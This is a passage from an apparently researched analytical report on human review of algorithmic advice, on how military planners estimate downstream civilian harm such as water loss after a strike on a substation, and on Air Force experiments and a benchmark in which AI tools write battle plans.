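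Kawakami and colleagues found that how much the workers relied on the score depended on their contextual knowledge, their beliefs about the tool's abilities, pressure from the organisation, and the difference between what the tool predicted and what they had to decide. The tool predicted what might happen to a child over a long period, while the screener had to decide whether a report called for an investigation now. A planning tool can have the same problem if it predicts how long a railway will be out of action and the officer has to decide whether the strike is worth the harm to the town.

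Workers can also be wrong about what matters. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a post by researchers who studied the same tool, quotes a worker who said that someone's imprisonment ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". This may have been true of that family. But old convictions could still help predict risk across thousands of families, and one worker's experience is a poor way to judge whether they do.

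People can also use the claim that an algorithm lacks context as an excuse to ignore it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams reviewed 207 reports, some with a risk score. When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm relied too much on old data or lacked context. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision. The caseworkers may often have been right, since even a child with the top score had only a 35 per cent chance of removal within two years, but they could have given the same explanation when they were wrong.

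A worker with a tool can still do better than a worker alone. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, Grimon and Mills found that hospitalisations for child injuries fell by 21 per cent when workers had access to an algorithm. The result supports using such tools, but we can't infer from it how often the workers were right when they disagreed with the algorithm.

### Judges and hiring managers who overrode good advice

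Some American bail judges see an algorithm's recommendation when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. For most judges, the overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness.

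The difference between the judges matters more than the average. Some judges beat the algorithm, apparently because they found useful information in the courtroom that was not in the data, or at least used it better. Angelova and colleagues offer suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant private information and overreacted less to striking events. A court that stopped all judges from overriding the algorithm would lose the contribution of these judges but avoid the more common mistakes of the rest.

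Hiring managers did badly too. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers learned whether an applicant scored in the top, middle or bottom group but could still hire whom they liked, according to *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. Testing increased the average time that new employees stayed by about 15 per cent. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who more often appeared to go against the test made worse hires on average.

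A manager who has interviewed an applicant has information that the test lacks, such as how the applicant talks and dresses. But this information may do little to help predict how long the applicant will stay, and it may bring the manager's prejudices into the decision. Similarly, an officer may have a strong impression of a town from news footage or an earlier deployment that doesn't help her assess its water supply.

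### Why some overrides help

The screeners look much better than the judges and managers, partly because De-Arteaga and colleagues tested them against a malfunctioning tool, whereas the judges and managers were overriding tools that apparently worked as intended. People who ignore a tool at random will avoid some of its errors, and this helps more when the tool makes many errors. Random overriding can't fully explain the result, though, because the screeners investigated cases with understated scores about twice as often as other cases with similar scores.

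The rest of the difference probably depends on whether a person has relevant information, knows that the model lacks it, and gets feedback on earlier decisions. This explanation is an inference from separate results, because none of these studies varied all three conditions together, and screeners, judges and managers differ in many other ways.

Information the system lacks is useful only if it helps predict the outcome in the case at hand. The patient's history helped the radiologists do this, and the caller's account and the original records probably helped the screeners. Most judges' overrides were no better than random, which suggests that these judges either added nothing useful or made errors that cancelled out whatever they did add.

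A person who doesn't know what information the model used may count the same evidence twice, or leave out a fact because she assumes the model has it. In the demand experiment, people made better predictions once they knew which information the algorithm used. But knowing this is not always enough. The radiologists knew that the AI used only the X-ray, and the patient's history helped them about as much with the AI as without it. They still combined the AI's evidence with their own incorrectly.

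People often get one-sided feedback, which makes it hard to learn which of their doubts are worth acting on. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether the defendant would have come back to court. A hiring manager sees how long recruits stay but not how long rejected applicants would have stayed. The managers may also have had little reason to look into why people left, because their main duty was to fill vacancies.

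The evidence on feedback is the weakest of the three, because none of these experiments compared people who received feedback with people who did not. Experience alone can be hard to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12 per cent by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking so carefully. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring about the system as a whole but does not show which of these happened.

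### A planner who has never seen the town

Suppose the officer reviewing the substation works at a headquarters hundreds of miles away and has never visited the area. Distance alone does not disqualify her. The Allegheny screeners also worked from an office, but a caller who knew something about the family had just described the situation to them, and they could ask questions. The officer could be in a similar position if she could call an engineer at the town's water company. In a war, though, the company may be on the enemy's side, and nobody in the town is likely to know that a strike is being considered, so nobody is likely to call and warn her.

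The operator might have general knowledge without local knowledge. If she knows that substations often supply water pumps, she can suspect a problem without knowing whether this substation does so. She can't use this knowledge to judge which of two substations is safer to attack, but it may give her reason to check both. If one in three substations in the region supplies a pumping station with no reserve power, that rate alone could justify a pause before every non-urgent strike on a substation there, under the rule that compares expected harm with the disadvantages of delay.

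The operator also needs to know what the tool left out. A casualty estimate close to zero could mean that the software considered the pumping station and found that it has its own generators, or that it counted only the people living near the site. If she finds the station on a map, she may still approve the strike because she assumes the tool has the same map. A short list of what the estimate covers, with the date of the data, would show this more directly than a confidence level or an account of how the model works.

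Even if the display shows that the estimate leaves out water, the operator may not know how much harm to add. Averaging zero with her own guess of 40 deaths would give 20, which has no better basis than either number. She would do better to keep the tool's estimate for blast casualties, ask someone else about water and disease, and add the two estimates, since they cover different harms.

The planner gets worse feedback than the radiologist or the screener. A radiologist can sometimes learn from later tests that she was wrong, and a screener may hear from the investigator or receive another call about the same child. The planner is unlikely to learn what a strike did to the town's water, and if she cancels it, she will not find out how many people would have lost their supply. After 100 such decisions, she may have improved at predicting whether a bomb will stop the trains but not what will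 happen to the town, despite plenty of practice at both.

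## Whether planners can foresee downstream harm to civilians

A planner who never learns how her strikes affected a town's water supply has to work out those effects beforehand. American collateral damage estimation mainly predicts what a weapon will do to people and buildings close to the target. Those who plan and approve attacks are legally expected to consider wider effects as well.

### How American staffs estimate civilian harm

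The most detailed public account of the procedure is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). A later version is classified, according to Defense Daily, so current practice may differ in ways outsiders cannot see.

The analyst has to answer five questions. Has the staff positively identified the target? Are there civilians, protected buildings or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects? Could a different weapon or method spare them and still achieve the attack's objective? If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause? Would the harm be excessive, and does a higher commander have to decide?

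To answer them, she works through up to five levels of analysis, usually stopping at the first that gives a low estimate. At Level 1, she confirms that someone has identified the target and that the rules of engagement allow the attack. She then draws a boundary around the target, wide enough for nearly any American conventional weapon, and looks for homes, schools and other civilian objects inside it. If she finds none, and the target has no civilian function and would release nothing dangerous, the estimate is low.

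Levels 2 to 4 shrink the danger area by restricting the attack. Level 2 allows only precision-guided weapons, and Level 3 specifies the warhead and fuze. Level 4 normally requires the bomb to explode underground or inside the target, so earth or walls absorb the fragments. At Levels 1 to 3, a person standing in the open outside the danger area should have less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. The staff may also move the aiming point or take account of walls that would shield civilians.

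Level 5 produces a casualty estimate, which the Joint Chiefs require for every dual-use target. For each affected building, the analyst calculates

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor.

The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25, depending on the kind of building, the weapon and the distance. In an invented example, the substation has a control building of 2,000 square feet, entirely within the danger area. The population table gives one person per 1,000 square feet by day and nobody at night, and the factor is 1. The estimate is then two casualties by day and zero at night, so the staff might recommend a night attack. The number of people living in a town or city five miles away, whether 50,000 or a million, does not affect either figure.

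Under the 2015 rules, the staff compared the estimate of civilian casualties with a cut-off set for the operation. If the estimate exceeded the cut-off at every possible time of attack, the decision went to the Secretary of Defense or the president, unless they had delegated it. The Pentagon removed the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told the publication that commanders have to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable when they use such numbers. The cut-off would not have prompted that discussion about the substation, because an estimate of zero cannot exceed any cut-off.

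### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that the method does not account for weapons that malfunction, passers-by whose presence nobody could predict, or secondary explosions, such as when a bomb sets off ammunition stored at the target. They also warn commanders that the estimate is not an exact science.

The loss of electricity or water is not among those exclusions, but the casualty formula has no term for it. The analyst adds up casualties in buildings within the danger area, any human shields, and specialist estimates of hazards such as chemical plumes and floods. A pumping station would count as a civilian object to protect if it were inside the danger area, but not if it were five miles away, even if the strike put it out of action.

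Pylons that carry electricity to civilians are protected objects, and analysts have to take them into account. But the estimate is still low if nothing else is at risk, even when the staff cannot keep the weapon's effects away from the pylons. The method accounts for possible direct damage to a pylon, but not for whether a hospital depends on it.

An alert analyst could raise the risk to the town's water in two ways. One is to identify the target as dual-use, a category that the Joint Chiefs of Staff define to include power infrastructure and public utilities that serve both soldiers and civilians. The other is the Level 1 question of whether the attack would have widespread, long-term or severe effects on civilian health. If the analyst answers "yes", the target goes to medical or naval specialists. The question could cover disease after a water failure, but its examples are floods, uncontrollable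 fires and releases of toxic or radioactive material. An analyst who does not already suspect a problem with the water would therefore probably answer "no".

The same instruction warns of "cascading collateral effects" in its guidance on cyber and other information operations, where soldiers and civilians share networks. It says staffs need extensive intelligence to identify second- and higher-order effects, and acknowledges that no joint method existed for estimating them. Soldiers and civilians also share electricity grids, where a bomb can start a cascade just as a computer virus can.

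According to the Joint Chiefs, operational experience indicates that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, was one such case, rather than a failure to foresee a chain of effects. But recorded incidents are biased toward misidentification, because deaths from dirty water weeks after a strike are less obvious than a destroyed school and may never enter the military's records.

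When a target may escape, forward observers or aircrew can make a rough "field" estimate instead of waiting for a certified analyst. The Joint Chiefs call this a degraded form of the procedure. Even the standard estimate would not have covered the water, and the officer with ten minutes to decide may have less information than that estimate provides.

### What a reasonable commander should foresee

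The proportionality rule covers civilian harm that an attack "may be expected to cause", in the words of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that codified the rule. This includes harm beyond the area around the blast. Robinson and Nohle (2016), both legal advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), argue in *Proportionality and precautions in attack* that the rule covers any downstream harm that a reasonable commander would foresee from the information reasonably available at the time.

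This standard is more demanding than asking what the officer herself expected. Robinson and Nohle cite the trial of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, in which the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal asked what a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's circumstances could have expected. They also quote the lawyers Marco Sassòli and Lindsey Cameron, who think that an average person might not foresee that destroying electricity facilities would cut off the water, but that a reasonable military commander would. On that view, a commander cannot excuse the harm by saying that nobody on the staff foresaw it.

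Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, sets out the test in steps. The planner first asks whether the harm would occur without the attack. Harm that results from someone else's conduct, rather than from the attack's physical effects, does not count, so the planner would exclude the deaths of prisoners executed by the enemy in revenge for the strike. The planner then asks whether the harm is reasonably foreseeable. If it is, its likelihood affects how much weight it gets. Harm such as illness is not excluded just because several steps separate it from the bombing.

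Gillard gives an example similar to the substation case, in which an attack damages a power station, water purification stops and civilians die of disease. Such deaths count if each step was foreseeable. Planners may take expected repairs into account, but usually cannot give them much weight because war is so unpredictable. She considers relief from aid agencies too speculative to be given meaningful weight, and finds it perverse to use expected aid to justify causing more harm.

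What planners can reasonably foresee also depends on their time and resources. The treaty requires them to do "everything feasible" to check that an attack would not be disproportionate. This seems to include asking an engineer if the staff has time and can reach one. If the substation had been on a target list for a week, the staff could hardly excuse its ignorance because the last officer to see the plan had only ten minutes to review it.

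Some lawyers and governments take a narrower view of remote harm. The British lawyer Christopher Greenwood argued that an attacker "expects" only what is more likely than not. In 2002 he argued that planners should consider only the danger that unexploded bombs pose during an attack and in the hours after it, because later harm depends on too many unknowns. According to Robinson and Nohle, the United States and Pakistan supported this position on unexploded bombs, while Brazil, Norway, Switzerland and others thought that long-term effects should count. Kenneth Rizer, writing in a US Air Force journal in 2001, objected that an open-ended duty to consider indirect effects would open "a Pandora's box".

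The law professor Robert Kolb takes a middle position in *Indirect or Reverberating Excessive Collateral Damage in Modern IHL* (Lieber Institute, 2025). He accepts that indirect harm counts but thinks it becomes less foreseeable with each causal step. He says the law does not require a commander to assume the worst when it is doubtful whether excessive harm will follow. In one exercise he describes, a commander expects engineers to repair light damage to a power station quickly, but an exceptional shortage of spare parts prevents them. Kolb does not count the resulting harm as expected. Gillard would probably be more cautious about relying on the repair.

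The treaty's wording favours the broader view, because it requires the military advantage to be "concrete and direct" but puts no such limit on the civilian harm. The foreseeability test already addresses the narrower view's practical point that nobody can trace every consequence of a strike. A fixed limit of a few hours would exclude even consequences that are close to certain.

Greenwood's probability threshold can also exclude a serious risk. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the strike cuts power to the pumps, a 60 per cent chance that they then have no working generator, a 70 per cent chance that the outage outlasts the stored water, and an 80 per cent chance that enough people then drink unsafe water to start an outbreak. Each of these invented probabilities assumes that the previous step has happened, so multiplying them gives about a 30 per cent chance of an outbreak. If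 an outbreak would kill 40 people, the expected harm is about 12 deaths, but the officer would enter zero under a rule that counts only what is more likely than not.

### From the substation to disease

A planner can describe how a power cut usually leads to illness without knowing anything about the town affected, but she needs local facts to estimate the extent of the harm.

| Service | What may happen after the strike | What the planner needs to know |
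|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Everyone the substation supplies loses power | Who they are, whether the grid can reroute power, and how long a new transformer takes to arrive |
| Water | Pumps stop, and taps run dry once the tanks are empty | How much water and generator fuel the town has stored |
| Sewage | Waste backs up or flows untreated into rivers | Where it goes, and who drinks the water downstream |
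| Hospitals | Staff rely on generators and cut back on treatment | How many patients need power, and how long the fuel will last |
| Disease | People drink or wash in contaminated water | Whether they have chlorine, bottled water and working clinics |

These effects also reinforce one another. Untreated sewage can contaminate the river that supplies the town's water, and hospitals receive more patients just as their power and water fail. When the only power plant in Gaza shut down in 2014, reportedly after Israeli shelling, the outage cut water pumping and sewage treatment and left hospitals more dependent on generators, according to Kolb. It also shut off refrigerators and forced bakeries to make less bread.

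A town's condition before a strike also affects how much harm the strike does. Robinson and Nohle give the example of a water plant already working at half its capacity, where further damage would do more harm than at an intact plant. Sanctions can keep out spare parts, and fighting can keep repair crews away. The way damage to infrastructure harms civilians is well enough known that the ICRC's *War in cities* (2017) calls some effects on health care and water "objectively foreseeable". A non-specialist could learn this general pattern quickly, but would still have to find out which pumps a particular substation supplies.

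### Iraq's power system in 1991

The American-led coalition bombed Iraq's power system in early 1991. The attacks cut generating capacity to 15 per cent of its pre-war level, according to Robinson and Nohle. Hospitals lost capacity and could not refrigerate enough vaccines, and the country could no longer treat its sewage properly.

Lawyers and investigators disagree about whether planners could have foreseen this. Kolb thinks there was too little awareness of such long-term effects at the time, and that the war itself made them common military knowledge. But a US Defense Intelligence Agency paper from 22 January 1991, five days after the bombing began, predicted more disease in Baghdad because water purification, waste disposal and electricity were failing, and similar problems in any other Iraqi city with damaged infrastructure. Thomas Nagy quotes the declassified paper in *The Secret Behind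 the Sanctions* (2001).

The paper shows that, during the first week of the war, someone in the American government could work out the chain of events leading to civilian harm, but not that the people choosing targets had read the paper.

Some planners apparently foresaw the harm to civilians and went ahead. Better foresight would not have stopped those who saw the harm as useful. In June 1991 Barton Gellman of the *Washington Post* quoted an Air Force planner who said the attacks on infrastructure were meant to "accelerate the effect of the sanctions".

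The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), a study commissioned by the US Air Force, reported that other planners, in the theatre, had tried to limit the damage by targeting transformers and switching yards instead of generator halls, which take longest to repair. The units that chose the exact aiming points did not act on this foresight, and aircraft hit many generator halls anyway.

Estimates of the deaths vary widely and measure different things. Robinson and Nohle cite an estimate of 70,000 civilian deaths from the attacks on the power system, which they call conservative and trace to the analyst William Arkin. *A Case Study in Estimating Casualties from War and Its Aftermath* (Beth Osborne Daponte, 1993) puts deaths from post-war health effects at 111,000, compared with about 3,500 civilians killed directly in the war. *Effect of the Gulf War on Infant and Child Mortality in Iraq* (Ascherio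 et al., 1992) uses a household survey to estimate more than 46,900 excess deaths among children under five between January and August 1991.

None of these methods can cleanly separate the effects of bombing power stations from those of sanctions, the uprisings after the war and the government's violent response to them. Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing Views on Child Mortality and Economic Sanctions in Iraq*, found no sign in later surveys of a huge and enduring rise in child deaths from 1991, though a shorter rise that year is still possible. The loss of power very probably contributed to many deaths, but 70,000 is a rough estimate and planners should not use it to predict how many people a similar attack would kill.

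The experience changed some later choices. During the 1999 Kosovo war, NATO sometimes dropped carbon-graphite filaments, which short-circuit electrical equipment without destroying it, partly to reduce long-term harm to civilians. A similar option might suit the officer with the substation, because she may need to cut the power for only a few hours to delay one loaded train.

### The explosion at Hawija in 2015

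On the night of 2–3 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives inside detonated and devastated the surrounding district. The causal chain was much shorter than the one in Iraq in 1991, because most of the deaths followed within moments.

The planners knew the building contained explosives and chose to attack at night, when they expected few people to be nearby. The Dutch defence ministry later said that strikes on similar factories had led the planners to expect the damage to stay within the industrial area. They had therefore considered a secondary explosion but badly underestimated it. Past strikes are a poor guide when one factory may hold many times more explosives than another.

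They also lacked important context. Displaced families were living in the industrial area, according to *After the Strike* (2022), a report by the peace organisation PAX, the Iraqi group Al-Ghad and researchers at Utrecht University. A Dutch commission led by the former minister Winnie Sorgdrager found in January 2025 that the Dutch had depended heavily on their partners' intelligence and had not properly recognised the risk to civilians.

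The number of deaths is again uncertain. The Dutch government said in 2019 that about 70 people had died, including civilians and fighters, while *After the Strike* counted at least 85 civilians. These estimates differ much less than those for Iraq in 1991, partly because investigators could ask families which of their relatives had died in one explosion, instead of estimating how many people would have died without a war.

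Six months after the strike, the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued the instruction that excludes secondary explosions from the estimate because nobody can predict them consistently. Commanders must keep the risk in mind, but the instruction includes no method for calculating it. The law can still require them to consider a secondary explosion if it is foreseeable, as it plainly is at a bomb factory.

### Why people misjudge delays

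Even a planner who knows every link in the chain may misjudge how events will develop. In one of the experiments that the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner describes in *The Logic of Failure* (1989), twelve participants governed a simulation of Tanaland, an imaginary region in Africa, with almost unlimited power. Most improved food supplies and medical care without foreseeing that the population would then grow until it outran the food, causing a famine.

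In another simulation, 48 participants each spent ten simulated years as mayor of the small town of Lohhausen. The better mayors asked more questions about why things happened and tested their assumptions. Intelligence test scores did not predict success. In a third simulation, experienced managers did better than students, which suggests that practice in running complicated organisations helps, though managers and students also differ in other ways.

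In *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2009) used much simpler problems. They showed people a graph of how many shoppers entered and left a store each minute. Over 90 per cent could say when the most people entered, but fewer than half could say when the most people were inside, and about 30 per cent could say when the fewest were. Many seemed to assume that the number inside would rise and fall with the number entering. Strong technical training, familiar settings and greater motivation did not reliably prevent the error.

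Delays also make planning harder. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), Sterman analysed a game in which teams that included students and executives managed a beer supply chain and had to wait several weeks for each order to arrive. Players kept ordering more because they forgot about the beer already on its way, and their average costs were about ten times the lowest achievable.

A town's water supply combines both difficulties. Suppose its tanks hold 1,200 cubic metres, people use 100 an hour, and the pumps normally replace all of it. After the strike cuts power to the pumps, the tanks last 12 hours, so nobody goes short at first. Once the tanks are empty, engineers restore half the power and the pumps deliver 50 cubic metres an hour. A planner watching the electricity figures would see a recovery, but the town is getting only half the water it needs. Even with full power, the tanks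 will not refill until the pumps deliver more than people use.

These experiments cannot show how often military planners make such mistakes, because most participants were students, no lives were at stake, and no task involved a real power grid. A water engineer who has managed outages might do much better. Still, the results suggest that telling a former pilot which pumps a substation supplies may not be enough, because she could still expect the harm to end when power returns.

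### What AI could reveal or hide

Computers are good at this kind of calculation because they can keep track of tanks, fuel and delays and account for what is already on the way. In March 2026, the independent legal researcher Yéelen Marie Geairon argued in *Deciding under algorithms* that AI could therefore make downstream harm easier to foresee. One of her examples is an electrical substation that serves both an army and a town. A model of the grid could estimate how long an outage would last, which areas it would affect, and the consequences for hospitals and water supplies.

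Civilian organisations already use comparable tools. Geairon cites power companies that model cascading failures and disaster planners who simulate the effects of damaged infrastructure. This makes the military use plausible, but an army attacking another country's grid lacks the equipment records that a power company usually has, and it cannot correct its model after each outage as the company can.

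Geairon also warns that planners may overlook gaps in a model's data because a detailed map with precise probabilities can seem to include everything important. In wartime, people repair equipment with whatever they have, connect to other networks and use informal routes that appear in no database. She expects gaps like these to lead planners to underestimate delayed harm.

Connections missing from the model could lead it to overestimate or underestimate harm. If residents have rigged up a generator for the pumps and the model does not include it, the model will predict a water shortage that never happens. If they have run an unofficial cable from the substation to a clinic, the model will not predict the danger to the patients. Adding a safety margin to every estimate would not correct both errors. Planners need to know which connections someone has confirmed and which ones the software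 has inferred or never checked.

A model would also change what the law requires of its users. Gillard says that attackers must use the information they have, even if it is more than they could reasonably be expected to have. If the software predicts that a hospital will lose power, the commander can no longer claim not to have known. If it predicts no effect on the water supply, a reasonable commander, who knows that pumps need electricity, may still have grounds to ask whether the model includes them.

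How well military tools do any of this is unknown. Geairon notes that there is little public documentation of their uses and technical details, and she offers an argument rather than a test. No known public test measures how accurately planners predict cascading harm to civilians, or whether AI helps them. Defence officials can check predictions of blast damage against photographs taken after a strike. To check a prediction about water, they would need records of who lost their supply, for how long, and what illness followed.

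Researchers could take past power cuts caused by storms, equipment failures or attacks, give planners only the information available beforehand, and ask which pumps and hospitals would fail, when, and for how long. Some planners would work alone, some with software and some with an engineer. For some of the planners using software, the researchers could delete a pumping station from the software's map and see whether anyone asked where the town got its water.

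## Exercises and benchmarks in which AI writes the plan

Since April 2025, the US Air Force has run a series of experiments in Las Vegas to test how well AI tools write battle plans. In these experiments, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), companies build planning software, and military personnel work through simulated battles with and without it. The published results suggest that the best tools write more workable plans than people working outside their own field. They include very little information on how the plans would affect civilians.

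### Ten plans in eight seconds

For DASH-2 in July 2025, six companies and an Air Force team had two weeks to build software that chooses a weapon system for an identified target. The users were air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes software that ranked the available weapon systems and often explained the ranking, which made the battle managers more confident.

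The official release, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the machines answered in less than ten seconds, produced 30 times more options than teams without AI, and were about as accurate as people. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the experiments, was more cautious in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He said that the software wrote ten plans in roughly eight seconds while people wrote three in about 16 minutes, but that not all of the software's plans would work.

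Both accounts of the plans' quality can be true, because people also wrote flawed plans. But a machine that makes errors as often as people and produces far more plans will produce far more bad ones. One company's tool gave valid recommendations about 70 per cent of the time, though a single correction would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, about one plan in a batch of three would be bad, as would about 90 in a batch of 300.

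The speed figures are harder to reconcile. Cutting the time from 16 minutes to eight seconds is a 120-fold gain, while Breaking Defense calculates a 400-fold gain based on the time per plan. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop that recommendations came 16 times faster. He may have been measuring a different part of the process or averaging over several tools.

General Claude described a bad plan in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software matched a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target without allowing for cloud. To catch this error, an operator has to know how the weapon finds its target, that cloud can block infrared, and what the weather will be when the weapon arrives. A former pilot would probably know the first two and ask about the third, so the officer reviewing the substation might catch it.

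Battle managers may be worse at spotting errors in plans that use weapons they don't know well, such as a missile on a destroyer. The DASH-2 scenario included Army and Navy weapons as well as space and cyber systems, and one battle manager, Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger, told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of them. He thought the software was useful for this reason, because it could suggest options he would never have considered. But his lack of training is also a reason to doubt that he could tell when one of those options was wrong.

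### Reviewing 6,000 options in an hour

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 options per problem, with three minutes to consider them. An operator who spent the whole hour reviewing would have this much time:

| Options read per problem | Options read in total | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6,000 | 0.6 seconds |
| 30 | 600 | 6 seconds |
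| 3 | 60 | 1 minute |

Spending a minute on every option would take 100 hours. The staff wouldn't do this, because they need only a few good options for each problem and the software ranks them. But an operator who reads only the top three leaves the software to reject the other 297. Ohlund said the tools ranked options by the commander's intent and the changing situation. If the intent is to halt the railway for as long as possible, an option that cuts its power for a few hours and spares the town could rank 200th.

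A long list of options helps if their errors are unrelated. If each option had an independent 30 per cent chance of being invalid, the top three would all be invalid less than 3 per cent of the time. But software that ignores cloud will make the same mistake with every infrared weapon on the list. An operator who knows about the cloud can rule out all of those options, while one who doesn't may choose any of them. And if the software has no data on water pumps, all 300 ways of destroying the substation carry the same danger to the town, so the operator can't reduce it by choosing carefully among them.

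The staff could use the time saved to check the plans. If they still spent 16 minutes on each problem, they would have about a minute and a half for each of General Claude's ten plans. They may prefer to handle more problems instead. In May 2026 the Air Force held a larger experiment called MASH, which combined several tools. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Capt. Adam Sochia, a battle manager, says that one tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that the software let them finish five or six. If that took the same time, they had about ten minutes for each, including any checking.

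### The tool that scored 97 per cent

In DASH-3, held in autumn 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel and AI tools planned whole courses of action for problems that included an airstrike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base, and protecting a drifting Navy ship. Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the best tool's plans showed "97% viability and tactical validity". People took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met the standard.

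The release does not define "viable", and the Air Force judged the plans itself. Ohlund said the tools factored in risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces, so the word probably meant that the available forces could carry out the plan in time. The judges may also have considered the risk to civilians, since battle managers are supposed to do so when choosing a weapon. But the Air Force has not said that a plan would fail if it cut off a town's water.

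The 97 per cent is the score of the best of several tools, and the Air Force has not published the scores of the others. Picking the best result after the event tends to overstate how good that tool is. For example, if seven hypothetical tools each wrote viable plans 80 per cent of the time and judges scored 30 plans from each, the top tool would score nearly 90 per cent on average by luck alone. A headquarters that bought any of the seven would still get viable plans only 80 per cent of the time. Luck is unlikely to explain most of the gap between the best tool and the people in DASH-3, though, because seven tools only as good as the people would very rarely produce a score near 97 per cent.

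The human planners also had several disadvantages, which Ohlund described in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately took them beyond their normal training and put them under pressure. One planner was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data, which the human planners often forgot or misremembered. The winning company had cleaned up all of this material so that its software could read it. In a real war, information may arrive too fast for that.

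DASH-3 therefore shows that people who are partly non-specialists write many unworkable plans. They may still be better at judging plans than at writing them, since people can spot some flaws in plans they could not have written. The Air Force could have tested this by counting how often they accepted a tool's unworkable plans, but it has published no such figure. It did report that their trust grew. Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first, said that some of the AI's answers were "about 80% solutions", which increased her trust. Incomplete answers like these are a good starting point if the operator can tell what is missing.

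The experiment also did little to test the kind of error General Claude had described. The simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers announced its effects themselves, such as the closure of an airfield. A high score therefore doesn't show that the tools had stopped choosing infrared weapons on cloudy days. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can execute.

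### When rejecting a plan costs lives

Even with these reservations, the DASH-3 results are a reason not to count every human objection as a gain for safety. Unworkable plans can kill people, for example if aircrew run out of fuel or a weapon misses and hits a house. The DASH-3 rates imply that if a staff replaced 100 plans from the best tool with its own, 52 would be unworkable instead of 3.

Selective rejection can also reduce the number of workable plans. Suppose a hypothetical reviewer rejects half of the tool's unworkable plans and a tenth of its workable ones, and replaces each with her own, which works 48 per cent of the time. After she replaces about 11 of the 100 plans, about 93 are workable, four fewer than if she had approved them all. Writing the replacements also takes her about three and a half hours, at 19 minutes each. A better reviewer would return a doubtful plan to the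 tool with a correction, such as "no infrared weapons tonight", instead of writing a new one.

But this calculation includes only what the judges scored. The plan to destroy the substation might well be among the 97, with the right weapon, enough fuel and a strike before the train leaves. If ten of the 97 viable plans would each cut off a town's water, the score would still be 97. A reviewer who stopped some of those ten could save many lives, but she would be scored only as having replaced workable plans with worse ones. An armed force that judged its reviewers by viability would therefore teach them to stop objecting.

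The same problem applies to comparisons between the tool and the human staff. The people in DASH-3 may have written worse plans by the Air Force's standard but been more likely to ask about the town, or they may have been worse at both. To find out, someone would have to score both sets of plans for harm to civilians.

### MA-Bench and the missing sentences

Much more is public about *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from October 2026. It tested 20 language models on mission analysis, the stage at which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which also makes a planning tool for the American military.

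The benchmark has ten invented crises. For each, a model receives ten to twelve documents, such as orders, intelligence summaries and legal annexes, some of them incomplete or contradictory. It then writes a brief of up to 3,000 words on the tasks, limits and risks, and on the facts the commander still needs. Experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail items for grading the briefs. Most are conclusions a brief should contain, and about 12 per cent are mistakes it should avoid, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

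The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. A second score gives important items more weight and subtracts points for mistakes, with 1 being a perfect brief. The 16 models in the main comparison scored between 0.30 and 0.57 on this measure. With only ten crises, small differences between models mean little. The planners who helped with the study wrote no briefs, so the study cannot show whether a human staff would do better or worse than 62 per cent.

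Models met 58 per cent of the requirements when one document stated the answer, 49 per cent when they had to combine several facts, and 33 per cent when they had to infer a judgement that no document stated. They were especially weak at identifying what the commander would need to know before later decisions, meeting 31 per cent of those requirements. More computing effort changed a model's weighted score by at most 0.08, and did not always improve it.

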